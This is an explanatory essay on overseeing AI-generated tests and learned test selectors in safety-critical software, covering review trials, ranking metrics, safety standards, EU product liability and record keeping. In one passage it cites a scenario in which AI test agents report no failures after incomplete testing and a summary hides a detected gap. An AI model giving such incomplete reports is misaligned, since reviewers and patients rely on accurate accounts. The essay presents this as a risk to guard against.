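Using AI to review tests is cheap and avoids the boredom a human reviewer may feel after ten of them. *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) tries AI review on assurance cases, which are structured arguments, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe or secure. Assurance cases are hard for people to review well. One for an air traffic control system can exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents, and reviewers sometimes check the presentation more than the argument.

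Yu and colleagues turned established review criteria into formal rules and used the rules to write prompts. They then used the prompts to have four language models review assurance cases from healthcare, automotive and computing. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the best reviews, followed by GPT-4.1. The researchers concluded that the models could assist human reviewers but not yet replace them, because the models sometimes reported problems that did not exist or made comments too general to be useful.

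Newer models may well do better than those in the experiment. The experiment rated how coherent, useful and informative the reviews were, but a review can score well on all three and still miss a critical flaw. The main safety question, whether reviews catch such flaws, therefore remains open.

*DeCon* (2025) presents a tool for detecting incorrect assertions in generated tests. A language model uses a function's description and a few worked examples to write general conditions that any correct result must meet, and the tool checks the assertions against those conditions. It detected more than 64 percent of the incorrect ones. Kaufman and colleagues' programmers caught 49 percent of the incorrect assertions they reviewed for functions from the same collection, but they judged different assertions, chosen to exclude trivial ones, so the figures do not show that the tool is better than people.

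If a tool with a 64 percent catch rate checked the 32 tests that an engineer had missed, about 12 would remain undetected, provided that its misses were unrelated to the engineer's. If it caught only faults that the engineer had found, all 32 would remain. AI models often make the same mistakes as each other, so using an AI reviewer is riskier when an AI generated the tests than when a person wrote them. A team can include the AI reviewer in the planted-fault trial and count the tests that both it and the engineer missed.

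The team should read the AI reviewer's comments as well as its verdict. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) reports a test of Anthropic's Claude 5.5 models on patches that looked right but were wrong. In one setting, the Haiku model accepted 28 wrong patches but described the defect in 16 of those reviews. A process that recorded only "accept" would have lost those descriptions.

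Across the experiment, the models rejected 27 patches that counted as correct, but 24 of those reviews identified a real defect that a team would have missed by dismissing the rejection as a false alarm. In most cases, the official fix had the same defect.

An AI reviewer could list objections to generated tests, each with an input, the test's expected result and the result the requirement specifies. The engineer would see the list after making a first judgement, and could check each objection in seconds. An empty list should not count as approval, because the AI might have missed the same fault as the engineer.

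## Overseeing a tool that ranks or skips tests

When a selection tool skips the pump's air-in-line test, a reviewer has no result to read, so oversight has to start from a list of the skipped tests.

A tool that ranks or skips tests also makes too many decisions for people to approve one by one. Jungwirth, Nömmer and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Test Optimization Without Historical Failure Data*, studied BMW's autonomous-driving software, where developers made about 34,000 commits (saved sets of changes) in 90 days and one stage of testing had 6,091 tests. Scoring every test for every commit would mean about 2.3 million decisions a day. People can instead set the rules for skipping and check the results over time.

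### How a learned selector works

Besides a test's failure history and the code it covers, a ranking model can use other data about the test and the change. In *Reinforcement Learning for Test Case Prioritization*, Bagherzadeh, Kahani and Briand (2020) include the test's average running time and age. Jungwirth and colleagues add features of the current change, such as the number of files changed and how closely their names and folders resemble the test's. If someone edits a file in the pump's alarm folder, tests with "alarm" in their path look more relevant.

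The BMW study trained boosted decision trees on past test results. These are a series of small if-then trees in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. After each change, the trees together score every test, and the tool runs the highest-scoring tests until it reaches a limit, which may be a number of hours or a share of the suite.

Test failures are the most informative data, but they are scarce. *Comparative Study of Machine Learning Test Case Prioritization for Continuous Integration Testing* (Marijan, 2022) used industrial datasets in which 0.43 percent of tests failed at Cisco, 0.28 percent at ABB and 0.01 percent at Google. Many recorded failures are also flaky. Jungwirth and colleagues examined 1,065 failures in JabRef, an open-source reference manager, and found that more than 90 percent were flaky. A model trained on such data partly learns which tests are unreliable.

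They therefore tried training a model instead on whether developers had changed a test in the same commit as the product code, which requires no record of test results. The model was also more robust when the researchers deliberately corrupted some of the training labels.

A test selector may perform worse when it is new than it does later. Zhao, Hao and Zhang (2023), in *Revisiting Machine Learning based Test Case Prioritization for Continuous Integration*, compared 11 learned techniques on 11 open-source projects. The techniques' performance varied over time, mainly because the amount of training data changed. A cautious team would keep running every test for the first few months and record which tests the tool would have skipped.

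### Measuring a ranking with APFD

Researchers usually judge a ranking by its average percentage of faults detected (APFD), which is higher when failing tests come earlier. If each failing test reveals one fault, the formula is:

APFD = 1 − (sum of the failing tests' positions) / (*n* × *m*) + 1 / (2*n*)

Here *n* is the number of tests and *m* the number that fail. Suppose two tests in a suite of five fail, and the tool ranks them first and third. Their positions add up to 4, so APFD is 1 − 4/10 + 1/10 = 0.7. The best order, with the failures first and second, scores 0.8, and the worst scores 0.2. In a large suite with few failures, the best score is close to 1 and a random order averages about 0.5.

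Zhao and colleagues point out that APFD can be calculated only for runs with at least one failure. It also usually gives all failures equal weight, so an early failure in a screen-brightness test raises a ranking's score as much as an equally early one in an alarm test.

APFD can also hide a missed failure. Suppose 10 of 1,000 tests would fail. One tool puts nine of them in the first nine places and the tenth last. Another puts all ten in places 100 to 109. Both score 0.896, but if the budget allows only the first 300 tests to run, the first tool misses one failure and the second misses none. A safety team should therefore ask what share of failing tests the tool misses at the budget the team will use.

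### Missed failures in industry

On the BMW software, the model trained on past failures had an APFD of 0.96, and the model trained on which code and tests changed together had 0.91. Running recently failed tests first gave 0.76, and a random order gave 0.51.

These are good averages, but 39 percent of the failing tests in the study's three projects had no recorded earlier failure. A tool that relied on failure history alone would have had no basis for selecting them.

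Jungwirth and colleagues also examined the commits for which the second model ranked tests worse than chance. There were two at BMW. In both, the failing test covered a large part of the code and nobody had changed it during the study, so the model had little data from which to learn what the test was related to. This is worrying for safety work because a long-standing test of a whole emergency-stop function could also cover a lot of code and go unchanged.

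Teamscale, a software-quality product, had six such commits. In three, an earlier commit had caused the failure, but the tool looked only at the latest one. In two, developers had changed the failing test itself, and in the last, the link between code and test was very indirect. A team can prevent most of these misses with fixed rules that count every change since a test last ran and always run edited tests.

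*Targeted Test Selection Approach in Continuous Integration* (2025) reports that a selector caught 97 percent of failing tests by running 15 percent of the suite. It was trained on two months of a company's internal data and evaluated on the next two weeks. A version that also analysed the code did better but required too much computing power to deploy. According to Marijan, an earlier selector by Machalica halved the cost of testing and detected over 95 percent of individual test failures.

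Missing 3 to 5 percent of failures is reasonable in exchange for faster feedback if a full run follows. But the percentage doesn't show which failures the tool missed, and to a pump maker, a missed alarm failure would matter much more than a missed brightness failure. Outsiders can rarely investigate this. Pan and colleagues considered only six of the 29 studies they reviewed reproducible.

### SuiteBuilder at Westermo

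Westermo, a Swedish company, makes network equipment for trains, energy distribution and other industrial uses. Its nightly tests run on physical devices, and by 2014 they often had not finished when staff arrived in the morning. Engineers removed some tests by hand, meaning to restore them at weekends, but often forgot them for months. The rest ran in alphabetical order, so tests with names late in the alphabet were the least likely to run.

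The company's solution was SuiteBuilder, which Strandberg, Sundmark and colleagues described in *Experience Report* in 2016. It uses fixed rules rather than a trained model. Each rule gives a test a priority from 1 to 10, and the tool takes a weighted average:

| What the rule considers | Weight |
|---|---|
| How recently the test failed | 9.3 |
| Recent changes to related product code | 6.1 |
| Recent changes to related code in the test framework | 6.1 |
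| How long ago the test last ran | 4.1 |
| Fixed priority for the individual test | 2.6 |
| Fixed priority for its group | 2.2 |

The rule about the last run is meant to bring neglected tests back, but it does not guarantee that they run. A test with medium fixed priorities (5), no failure in the past 20 days and no related code changes averages about 2.1 if it has just run and about 4.1 after a long absence. A test that failed yesterday can score 5.9 even if it has just run, so the neglected test may still be left out on a night with many recent failures.

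In practice, the tool worked well. None of the 701 suites the researchers checked took more than 20 percent longer than expected. The share of failures found in the first third of each suite rose from about 27 percent in the 23 months before SuiteBuilder to two thirds in the 23 months after. Those figures exclude short suites and suites in which more than 40 percent of tests failed, which together accounted for 61 percent of the failures in the later period. With all suites included, the share rose from under a third to half.

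To check whether SuiteBuilder was leaving out any tests, the researchers compared one month of its suites with every test used over a year. Ninety-seven tests seemed to be missing, mostly for harmless reasons such as a changed parameter order or the test being too new. But two could not run because their identifiers had been accidentally duplicated, and somebody had removed a third by hand and forgotten about it. The researchers concluded that SuiteBuilder had not systematically omitted any tests, but the three lost tests are a good reason to repeat the comparison regularly.

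Strandberg, Afzal and colleagues speculate in *Automated System Level Regression Test Prioritization in a Nutshell* that the tool might miss some tests when a software version gets too little testing time. Strandberg (2021) also acknowledges in *Automated System-Level Software Testing of Industrial Networked Embedded Systems* that nobody outside the company can easily check its results.

Later work at Westermo showed that a sensible-looking rule for ranking tests can leave some of them unrun for long periods. Felding, Strandberg and colleagues (2024), in *Resource Constrained Test Case Prioritization with Simulated Annealing in an Industrial Context*, used records from 500 nights on which every test had run and simulated having less time for testing. When they ranked tests only by recent failures, the average time since a test last ran was about five times as long as with random selection.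 They also surveyed six developers and testers, whose wishes included running every test at least once a week.

### The 2021 ethics checklist

SuiteBuilder inspired the fictional tool in *Ethical AI-Powered Regression Test Selection*, in which Strandberg and colleagues identify three challenges. People may be unable to take responsibility for decisions they can't understand, bias in the tool or its users may distort the selection, and those affected may have had no say in the design. Having no say matters most when several projects compete for the same test equipment, because the tool's selection then determines whose software gets tested.

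They recommend explicability, supervision and diversity, and add ten questions. The table below paraphrases the questions, and its right-hand column suggests what a pump maker could offer in reply.

| Question | Possible evidence |
|---|---|
| How do people control the tool? | A list of tests it may never skip, and a way to force others to run |
| Can it explain its selection to a person? | A recorded reason for each skipped test |
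| Does it log decisions and malfunctions suitably? | A trial in which an engineer uses the log to trace a past failure |
| Who is responsible if it performs badly? | A name |
| Has the team considered the risks? | An analysis of what could happen if each safety test did not run |
| What would a just selection be? | An agreed rule for sharing equipment between projects |
| Does anyone monitor the effect of its decisions? | Days since each test last ran, and failures missed in full runs |
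| Could everyone with a stake take part in its design? | Comments from testers, developers and safety engineers |
| How do these people learn of its decisions? | A short daily list of skipped safety tests |
| How does it affect people's performance? | Testers' success at finding planted gaps, with and without the tool |

The checklist comes from the literature and the researchers' experience, not from an experiment. It sets no criteria for acceptable answers, so a team could answer all ten questions and still run a poor selector. The question about monitoring is probably the most useful because answering it can reveal a fault nobody suspects.

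### How long can a missed defect survive?

Suppose the pump maker has 1,000 tests and time for 300 a night. A change introduces ten defects, each of which makes a different test fail. The selector runs nine of those tests that night and skips the tenth. The team sees nine failures, fixes them and has no sign of the tenth defect.

How long it survives depends on the rule for forced re-running. The table counts the night of the change as night 1. It assumes the worst case, in which the selector keeps choosing the same tests, and that forced tests count towards the nightly 300.

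| Rule | Tests the selector can choose each night | Latest night on which the tenth test runs |
|---|---|---|
| No forced re-running | 300 | No limit |
| Every test at least once in 30 nights | 275 | 30 |
| Every test at least once in 7 nights | 183 | 7 |
| Every test each weekend, if the equipment is free | 300 on other nights | 7 |
| No selector; tests take turns | 0 | 4 |

Running the tests in rotation needs no AI and covers every test within four nights, but on average it would find only three of the ten defects on the first night. The selector finds most defects sooner but may never find the rest. The weekly rule limits that risk but lets the selector choose only 183 tests, so it might find fewer than nine defects on the first night.

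To illustrate automation bias, Strandberg and colleagues imagine a tool that should raise the priority of excluded tests after a week but, because of a programming error, does so only after a month. Under a strict rule, the same error at the pump maker would move the latest night an excluded test could run from 7 to 30. If the company released software every two weeks without a full test run, the defect could reach patients even though every nightly report looked normal.

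A small program independent of the selector could detect the error by reading the results database each morning and listing every test that has not run for more than seven days. The list would be empty if the weekly rule were working, but the error would cause tests to appear on it from the eighth day.

The team also needs occasional full runs to learn how much the selector misses. In this example, a full run on the same version would show that the selector had caught nine of ten failures. Wilson's formula, used earlier for reviewers, gives a 95 percent interval of about 60 to 98 percent, so one full run gives only a rough estimate of the true catch rate. Because failures are rare, collecting enough of them may take months. The team could get an answer sooner by planting defects in a copy of the code, although the selector may catch these more easily than real ones.

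### Explaining why a test did not run

Feature attribution can explain a learned ranking by dividing a test's score among the features that produced it. If the average score is 0.20 and the pump's air-in-line test scores 0.02, the attribution might be −0.11 for a clean failure history, −0.06 for being in a different folder from the changed files, and −0.01 for the small size of the change.

This describes the model's calculation more reliably than a language model's account of its own reasoning, but it doesn't show that the change doesn't affect the alarm. An engineer who knows that the edited file supplies the alarm's timer would see that the folder is a bad reason to skip the test.

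Jungwirth and colleagues averaged the attributions from SHAP, a common attribution method, to see what each model relied on overall. On the BMW software, the model trained on which code and tests changed together relied heavily on folder names shared by the test and the changed files, and on the number of files changed. A safety team could use such averages before deployment to check whether a model relies mostly on folder names.

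Rule-based selectors are easier to explain. Westermo required that a knowledgeable tester be able to understand SuiteBuilder's approach in under 15 minutes, and anyone can recalculate one of its priorities by hand. In his thesis, Strandberg counts rule-based tools as a type of AI and says that systems that learn from data sometimes lose explicability. The BMW results suggest that learning can improve a ranking, but the study compared its models with simpler rules than SuiteBuilder's, so it does not show how much a company would lose by choosing a tool like Westermo's.

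Either kind of tool can log which tests it skipped and why. The number of entries is the difficulty, since skipping 700 tests a night produces more than 250,000 a year. Strandberg and colleagues recall the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Its operators saw many error messages that they could not trace to any documentation, and as a result they developed "error message blindness".

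The full log should therefore go into a searchable file for investigations, and the daily report should contain only exceptions. For the pump, these might be safety tests that did not run, tests past their time limit, and tests skipped even though the code they cover had changed. If the report regularly runs to several pages, the team should fix the reporting rules.

Nobody appears to have published an experiment on whether explanations help testers notice a wrongly skipped test. The SuiteBuilder researchers interviewed test specialists, but mainly about manual work and forgotten tests. A company could run its own trial by giving testers a list of skipped tests that includes a few obvious mistakes and showing attributions to only half the testers.

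### Re-testing a certified change

Skipping a test during development usually only delays the discovery of a defect, because a full run before release should still expose it. If it does, the company pays for extra debugging, but no patient is put at risk. The full run only gives this protection if it covers the exact version that ships, so a late fix requires another full run.

A partial re-test of a product already in use is different because there may be no full run afterwards. Suppose the pump maker corrects a message on the screen of a certified pump, runs the 300 tests that its selector ranks highest, and ships the update without running the other 700. If one of those 700 would have exposed an alarm that fails to sound, the next person who could discover the defect is a nurse or a patient.

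Safety standards allow partial re-testing, but they expect the company to justify it by analysing what the change could affect:

- **Aviation.** DO-178C calls for the company to determine the area affected by a change and verify that area again. It mentions data flow, control flow, timing and traceability analysis as ways to find it.
- **Industry.** IEC 61508-3 requires an impact analysis before a software modification. It highly recommends re-verifying changed modules at every SIL, and affected modules from SIL 2 upwards.
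- **Medical devices.** IEC 62304, the standard for medical-device software, asks for testing that shows the change works and has not introduced unintended side effects.
- **Cars.** ISO 26262 requires an impact analysis for each change request, including its effect on safety.

None of these standards sets a percentage of tests to repeat, and none exempts tests that a model predicts will pass. A selector's score estimates how likely a test is to fail, given past patterns. A test that has not failed in ten years may still cover code that the new message shares with the alarm. A test should run unless the impact analysis explains why the change cannot affect the behaviour being tested.

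A learned selector can still help by adding tests. The company would first run every test the impact analysis requires, then use the selector to choose extra tests to run in the remaining time. If the change made one of these extra tests fail, that would also show that the analysis had missed a connection. A company that instead let the selector remove required tests would probably have to qualify the tool, in aviation perhaps to TQL-4.

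For many products, running every test is simpler. The pump maker can run 300 tests a night, so it could repeat all 1,000 in four nights. That would probably take less effort than justifying why it skipped 700 of them.

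## Assigning responsibility and keeping records

If a faulty test lets a defective alarm reach a patient, the pump maker is accountable to the regulator and usually to the patient, whether a person or a language model wrote the test. Responsibility within the company is harder to assign, because several people may have handled the test and each may have relied on another to check it.

### The manufacturer and its signatories

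The model provider trained the language model, and the tool vendor built the test generator around it. Both are normally accountable to the pump maker under a contract, which often limits compensation and leaves the pump maker to check the output. A pump maker that wants further commitments, such as notice before the model changes, has to negotiate them before buying the tool.

Safety regulation makes the company that seeks approval for a product responsible for it. In aviation, this is the applicant for the certificate, who declares that the design complies with the rules. In an EASA-approved design organisation, named compliance verification engineers sign the supporting documents. DO-178C also calls for a final summary of how the software met its plans and which problems remain. The same people sign these documents when a model wrote the tests.

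A car manufacturer answers to the approval authority for every aspect of a vehicle's type approval. ISO 26262 calls for a release record with the name and signature of the person responsible. In rail, companies record who holds each role in software development, and the validator agrees or disagrees with the release. For significant changes to the EU railway system, the organisation proposing the change also declares in writing that it has controlled the hazards.

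For the pump, EU medical-device law requires the manufacturer to have a person responsible for regulatory compliance, who ensures that devices are properly checked before release. The manufacturer may not penalise that person for doing the job properly. The law gives no equivalent protection to an engineer who reviews generated tests, although a company could adopt the same rule voluntarily.

### One test from prompt to release

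The table is one way to divide responsibility for the pump's air-in-line test. Job titles vary, but every row needs a name.

| Step | Who answers | What they answer for | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement | Its author | The alarm rule is right and clearly worded | Approved requirement |
| Choice of tool | Tool owner | The tool suits this use, and people use it as its classification assumes | Tool classification |
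| Prompt | Test engineer | The model receives the current requirement and not the alarm code | Saved prompt |
| Generation | Tool vendor and model provider, to the pump maker | The tool works as the contract describes | Contract and version notices |
| Acceptance | Reviewing engineer | The expected result follows from the requirement | Signature on that exact test |
| Verification | Verifier | The tests together cover the requirement, and somebody has explained every failure | Verification report |
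| Working conditions | Safety manager | Reviewers have the time and skill that the safety plan assumes | Safety plan and workload figures |
| Assessment | Independent assessor | The assessor's opinion that the evidence is adequate | Assessment report |
| Release | Manager authorised by the manufacturer | The decision to ship, given the known problems | Release record |

More than one person may have failed. If the test passes when there is air in the line and no alarm sounds, the reviewing engineer should have rejected it. But if the engineer had only thirty seconds to review each test, the safety manager should also explain why.

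The table includes the requirement's author because a test can follow a bad requirement perfectly. *AI as Consumer and Participant* (Ji, 2026) discusses an example from the specification of a systems-modelling language that requires a vehicle to stop from 100 kilometres per hour within 10 metres. That would take a deceleration of about 3.9 g, more than tyres can achieve on any road. The example does not record where the 10 metres came from or who proposed it. A reviewer could correctly approve a test that expects 10 metres, but only the requirement's author could explain the number.

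A signature also has to apply to a particular version of the test. *(Over)Reliance on Test Agents in AI-Assisted Software Testing* (Enoiu, 2026) describes a scenario in which one agent rewrites the boundary tests after a requirement changes and has a second check how the inputs interact. The second agent reports no failures, but it has tested only single interactions. A third detects the gap, but the summary that people read omits it.

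In that scenario, an engineer's approval of the old tests should not carry over to the new ones, and an agent's report that it has finished should not count as verification. Enoiu lists twelve kinds of overreliance, including trusting that another agent has completed a delegated task and assuming that an agent will ask for help when it needs it. He calls the list a working classification and acknowledges that no case-study evidence supports it.

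### The Product Liability Directive

Companies can divide responsibility among themselves by contract, but a contract cannot reduce an injured person's rights under *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024). Under the directive, a manufacturer is liable if a defect in its product causes death, personal injury or some damage to property or data. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) explains that the claimant does not have to show that anyone was careless.

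A careful review of the test is therefore not a defence in itself. A product is defective if it "does not provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect" or that the law requires. If the pump's alarm doesn't sound when there is air in the line, the patient can argue that the pump is defective without knowing who or what wrote the test.

The directive expressly counts software as a product, except free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A supplier that wrote defective alarm software for the pump could be liable alongside the pump maker, because the software is a component of the pump.

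The vendor's test generator is also a product, but it is probably not a component of the pump because it is not "integrated into, or inter-connected with" it. A patient might still argue that the generator was defective and caused the injury by writing a test that hid the fault. The vendor could reply that the pump maker's programmer made the mistake and that the instructions told customers to check every test. The directive does not settle this argument, and a patient would usually find it simpler to sue the pump maker.

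The pump maker cannot reduce what it owes the patient by showing that the vendor was also at fault. After paying, it can use the directive's right of recourse only against another company that is liable under the directive. If the vendor is not liable under the directive, the pump maker has to rely on its contract with the vendor or on other national law to recover any money.

Three possible defences are particularly relevant to a missed software defect:

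- **The defect was undiscoverable.** The manufacturer has to prove that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge. If a correct test would have exposed it, this defence will almost certainly fail. That the company's own AI tool missed the defect is beside the point.
- **The defect arose later.** A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on sale. It cannot use this defence if the defect comes from software within its control, including an update.
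- **The law required it.** The manufacturer has to prove that complying with legal requirements caused the defect. Following a voluntary testing standard would not be enough.

### Dates and national law

The directive applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The original text said after 9 December, but the old directive covers only products marketed before that date, so neither covered products marketed on 9 December itself. The European Union corrected the text in May 2026. The test date doesn't affect whether the directive applies, so a faulty test from 2025 could feature in a claim about a pump that first went on sale in 2027.

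An injured person will normally sue under the national law that implements the directive, because a directive does not by itself impose duties on private companies. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) lists three countries that had implemented the directive by late summer (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania) and twelve that had draft laws. Germany published its law on 27 October, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026). Ireland had not published a draft by 4 December, although the responsible department had said it would meet the deadline (Matheson, *The New EU Product Liability Directive*, 2026).

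Countries generally may not make the rules stricter or looser, but they have some choice about the defence for undiscoverable defects. Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to exclude it and that Germany will keep it except for genetic engineering products.

Liability rules may change further. In *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, Stanciuc (2026) reported in October that EU lawmakers were split over whether to bring back separate liability rules for AI. In the United Kingdom, the Law Commission is consulting until 14 January 2027 on bringing software and AI under strict product liability. Legal 500 expects the Law Commission's final report in late 2027, after which the government would decide whether to legislate.

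### What a court could ask for

Suppose air from a pump's line injures a patient and the pump's alarm stays silent. The manufacturer produces a report showing that the air-in-line test passed, but a language model generated that test, which wrongly specified no alarm as the correct result.

The patient must first present enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible. The pump's event log and a nurse's statement might be enough. The court can then order the pump maker to disclose relevant evidence it has, but only as far as is necessary and proportionate. A request for all evidence about the alarm tests is therefore more likely to succeed than a request for every prompt the company has written.

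The patient's lawyer might ask for:

- the alarm requirement in force when the pump went on sale, and any later changes to it
- the air-in-line test, its results, and the version of the software it ran on
- the prompt, the files sent with it, and the model's original output
- the name of the reviewer, the reason for acceptance, and the time allowed for the review
- the tool's classification and any measurement of how many faulty tests reviewers miss
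- complaints, earlier alarm failures, and records of any later correction

An expert who compared the test with the requirement would see that a pass meant the alarm had stayed silent when it should have sounded. The passing result, which had been the pump maker's best evidence, would then count against the company.

A court can require the company to present evidence in an easily accessible and understandable form, which Reed Smith notes may mean compiling or classifying material. If a prompt contains trade secrets, the court can still require disclosure while taking steps to keep the prompt confidential. Reed Smith also warns that communications with in-house lawyers are not privileged in many EU countries, so a frank email to one about rushed reviews may end up in court.

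In Germany, the court can also order third parties such as suppliers and software providers to disclose evidence. That could include the model provider, but A&O Shearman notes that third parties may refuse to reveal trade secrets and that the court does not presume a defect if they refuse. A pump maker that relies on the provider to keep its prompts may therefore be unable to get them when it needs them.

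The claimant normally has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the European Union's text makes this easier in several situations:

| What the patient shows | What the court presumes | In the pump case |
|---|---|---|
| The maker failed to disclose relevant evidence | The pump is defective | The maker withholds the test or its results |
| The pump breaks a mandatory safety rule intended to prevent this kind of damage | The pump is defective | Medical-device law requires the alarm to work |
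| An obvious malfunction caused the damage in ordinary or foreseeable use | The pump is defective | The log shows air in the line and no alarm |
| The pump is defective, and this kind of damage typically results from such a defect | The defect caused the damage | Air reaches the patient after the alarm fails |
| Technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, and a defect or causal link is likely | A defect, a causal link or both | The failure is intermittent, and experts cannot reproduce it |

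The pump maker can try to rebut any of these presumptions, but it needs evidence about the alarm itself, such as a correct test on the same software version or an examination of the pump.

The duty to disclose covers only evidence at the defendant's disposal, so a company that never saved the prompt is in a somewhat different position from one that withholds it. But missing records could help the patient show that proof is excessively difficult, and the company would lack material it might need for its own defence.

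The injured patient may also have a claim under national negligence law, which the directive leaves in place. The quality of the review matters a great deal in such a claim.

### Was it negligent to skip a check?

The lawyer Nanda Min Htin examines oversight using the Learned Hand formula in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, a commentary for Harvard's *Journal of Law & Technology*. US courts often use this formula to decide whether someone took reasonable care. Under it, a party is negligent if it fails to take a precaution whose burden *B* is less than the probability of harm *P* multiplied by the size of the loss *L*.

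Suppose a second engineer could independently work out the expected results of all the pump's alarm tests for €1,000. Without this check, there is a 1 in 2,000 chance that a faulty test will hide a defect that causes a €5 million loss, so the expected loss is €2,500. If the check removes 80 percent of that risk, it saves €2,000. It costs less than it saves, so a company that skipped it would be negligent under the formula. (The figures are invented.)

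Htin argues that the burden is often impossible to define for AI. If a hospital uses a model because it detects patterns in a scan that no doctor can see, verifying those patterns is beyond the doctor's ability. The argument is good for scans but applies less well to most generated tests. An engineer can compare an alarm test with a sentence in the requirements, and the company can measure how long that takes. The probability of harm is harder to estimate, although trials with planted faulty tests can supply part of the estimate.

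To make oversight more than a formality, Htin proposes duties for both the company using an AI system and its developer. The company would have to design the work around what people can actually do and train them to handle the system's failures. The developer would be presumed negligent after an unexplained harm unless it could show that it had followed a recognised risk-management standard. Both would have to monitor the system and report failures.

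Htin's description makes the EU presumption for complex cases sound slightly more favourable to claimants than it is. It includes the difficulty of proof but omits the other condition, that the defect or the causal link must be likely.

### The moral crumple zone

The main objection to making an engineer sign for each test is that the signature may only determine who gets the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a failure and so protects the technology. The term comes from the part of a car that deforms in a crash to protect the people inside.

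On a podcast from the Oxford Internet Institute, the researcher Johann Laux illustrates the idea with two Boeing crashes. People at first blamed the pilots, but an automated system had kept pushing the planes' noses down. Htin uses the 2018 collision in which a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Uber settled with the victim's family, while prosecutors charged the safety driver with negligent homicide. The driver had been streaming a television programme, so the case is a weaker example of a person who could not have prevented the accident. Htin argues that people who passively monitor a mostly reliable system tend to lose attention, and that companies should expect this.

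These cases involve people operating vehicles, but a test reviewer can end up in the same position. An engineer with one working day to approve 2,000 tests has about 14 seconds for each. Even with enough time, a reviewer will miss some faulty tests and sign off on them. If one of them hides a fatal defect, investigators will examine a single wrong number that the reviewer signed for, and the mistake will look obvious because they already know where to look.

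Strict product liability gives the reviewer some protection, since the patient's claim under the directive is against the company, not its employees. The reviewer could still face dismissal, a ruined reputation or, in a serious case, prosecution.

The usual argument for naming a reviewer is that people take more care when they have to put their name to a decision. If nobody is named, everyone may assume that somebody else checked the expected result. Requiring a signature also gives the reviewer some power, because they can refuse to sign. This is a strong argument, but the size of the deterrent effect is uncertain because none of the experiments on generated assertions varied whether participants had to sign for their answers. Fear of blame can also backfire if it makes reviewers hide mistakes or reject every doubtful test.

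Both arguments are right about different situations, so the company should keep the signature and make sure that the person signing has the time, authority and competence to do the job.

The company should set the time allowed for review by measuring how long careful review takes on its own tests. If the number of tests doubles, it needs to add reviewers, delay the release or cut the number of tests, rather than just ask reviewers to concentrate harder.

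Reviewers have authority if they can reject a test, ask for the source requirement, and delay the release without being penalized. They have very little authority if a manager can overrule a rejection without signing for the decision. When a manager does overrule a rejection, the record should name the manager instead of the reviewer.

Competence means understanding the product and recognising the tool's mistakes. Laux points out that a company can give an overseer two sheets of instructions and record the requirement as met, but it would have to test that person to learn whether the instructions worked. It could do this by planting faulty tests among those the person reviews. Under Htin's proposal to train people on failures, reviewers would also see real faulty tests before they start approving new tests.

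After an accident, the company should ask whether another qualified engineer, with the same information and workload, would probably have caught the error. If 19 of 20 reviewers caught similar faults planted as a test, the reviewer may have been careless, although even careful people occasionally miss something. If only 2 of 20 caught them, the company relied on a check it had reason to know did not work, and blaming the reviewer would be unfair.

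Practitioners may pay too little attention to assigning responsibility and keeping records. In *Ethical Challenges and Software Test Automation*, Strandberg, Enoiu and Frasheri (2025) developed a questionnaire covering nine themes: human control and responsibility, justice and fairness, explainability (including logging and monitoring), human-centric risks, stakeholder involvement, effects on human relations, technical risks, sustainability and waste, and privacy. They tried it on four experts and then surveyed 54 people with varied backgrounds in test automation.

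Participants agreed that explainability, privacy and technical risks were important, but the survey showed that they gave little consideration to human-centric risks. As Enoiu summarises them, the questions on control and responsibility resemble those in the 2021 checklist for test selection, such as how people stay in control and who is responsible for poor performance. A company should answer these questions before an accident happens. The survey measured opinions rather than what happened to reviewers who missed something, and it was not limited to people in safety-critical work.

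### Records to keep for each test

To judge a reviewer fairly or answer a court's questions, a company must keep more than the final test and a mark of approval. The explanation record covers the reasoning behind the test, but the company also needs a history of how the test got into the suite.

| Record | What to save | What it can show later |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Exact model and tool versions, settings and date | Whether a known fault in that version affects the test |
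| Prompt | Full text, including the tool's standing instructions, and every attached file | Whether the model saw the product code |
| Source requirement | Identifier, version, wording and origin | Whether the requirement was wrong |
| Output | The test exactly as the model wrote it | Whether the error came from the model |
| Edits | Every change, with its author and date | Who changed the expected result |
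| Reviewer | Name, role, time available and number of tests that day | Whether a proper review was possible |
| Reason for acceptance | One sentence linking the requirement to the expected result | What the reviewer actually checked |

For the pump, a useful reason would be "the requirement calls for an alarm when there is air in the line during infusion, and the test expects one". A reason such as "looks good" would be little more useful than a blank field.

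Software can save most of these records automatically. It can also store a digital fingerprint of the approved test, which is a short code calculated from the test's text. If anyone edits the test, its fingerprint will no longer match the stored one. Ji, like Seres, wants engineering records to distinguish AI-written material from human work.

A company cannot reliably recreate a test by saving only the prompt and asking the model again later, because the model chooses words randomly and may have been updated. A tool that searches project files may also retrieve different ones because somebody has edited them. Ji similarly writes that the same engineering model produces a different answer to a question when the tool version or prompt changes, and that the record provides no way to choose between the answers.

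Even with random choice turned off, tiny calculation differences can change a model's output. Computers round decimal numbers, so the order in which they add them can affect the result. On most computers, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 differs very slightly from 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3). A server that processes several requests together may add numbers in a different order when it is busy. If "199" and "200" are almost equally likely to come next, the rounding difference can determine which one the model writes, and everything after it may change too.

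Running the prompt again can help investigators estimate how often a model makes a particular mistake, but it cannot show what the model originally wrote. A correct new test does not prove that an engineer introduced the error in the old one.

Detailed records, especially measurements of missed faults, might help a patient who brings a claim, and some managers may worry about this. But under strict liability the patient can win without them, and a company that avoided measuring how many faults its reviewers missed would find it hard to argue that it had taken reasonable care. The records are also the reviewer's best evidence that the workload was impossible.

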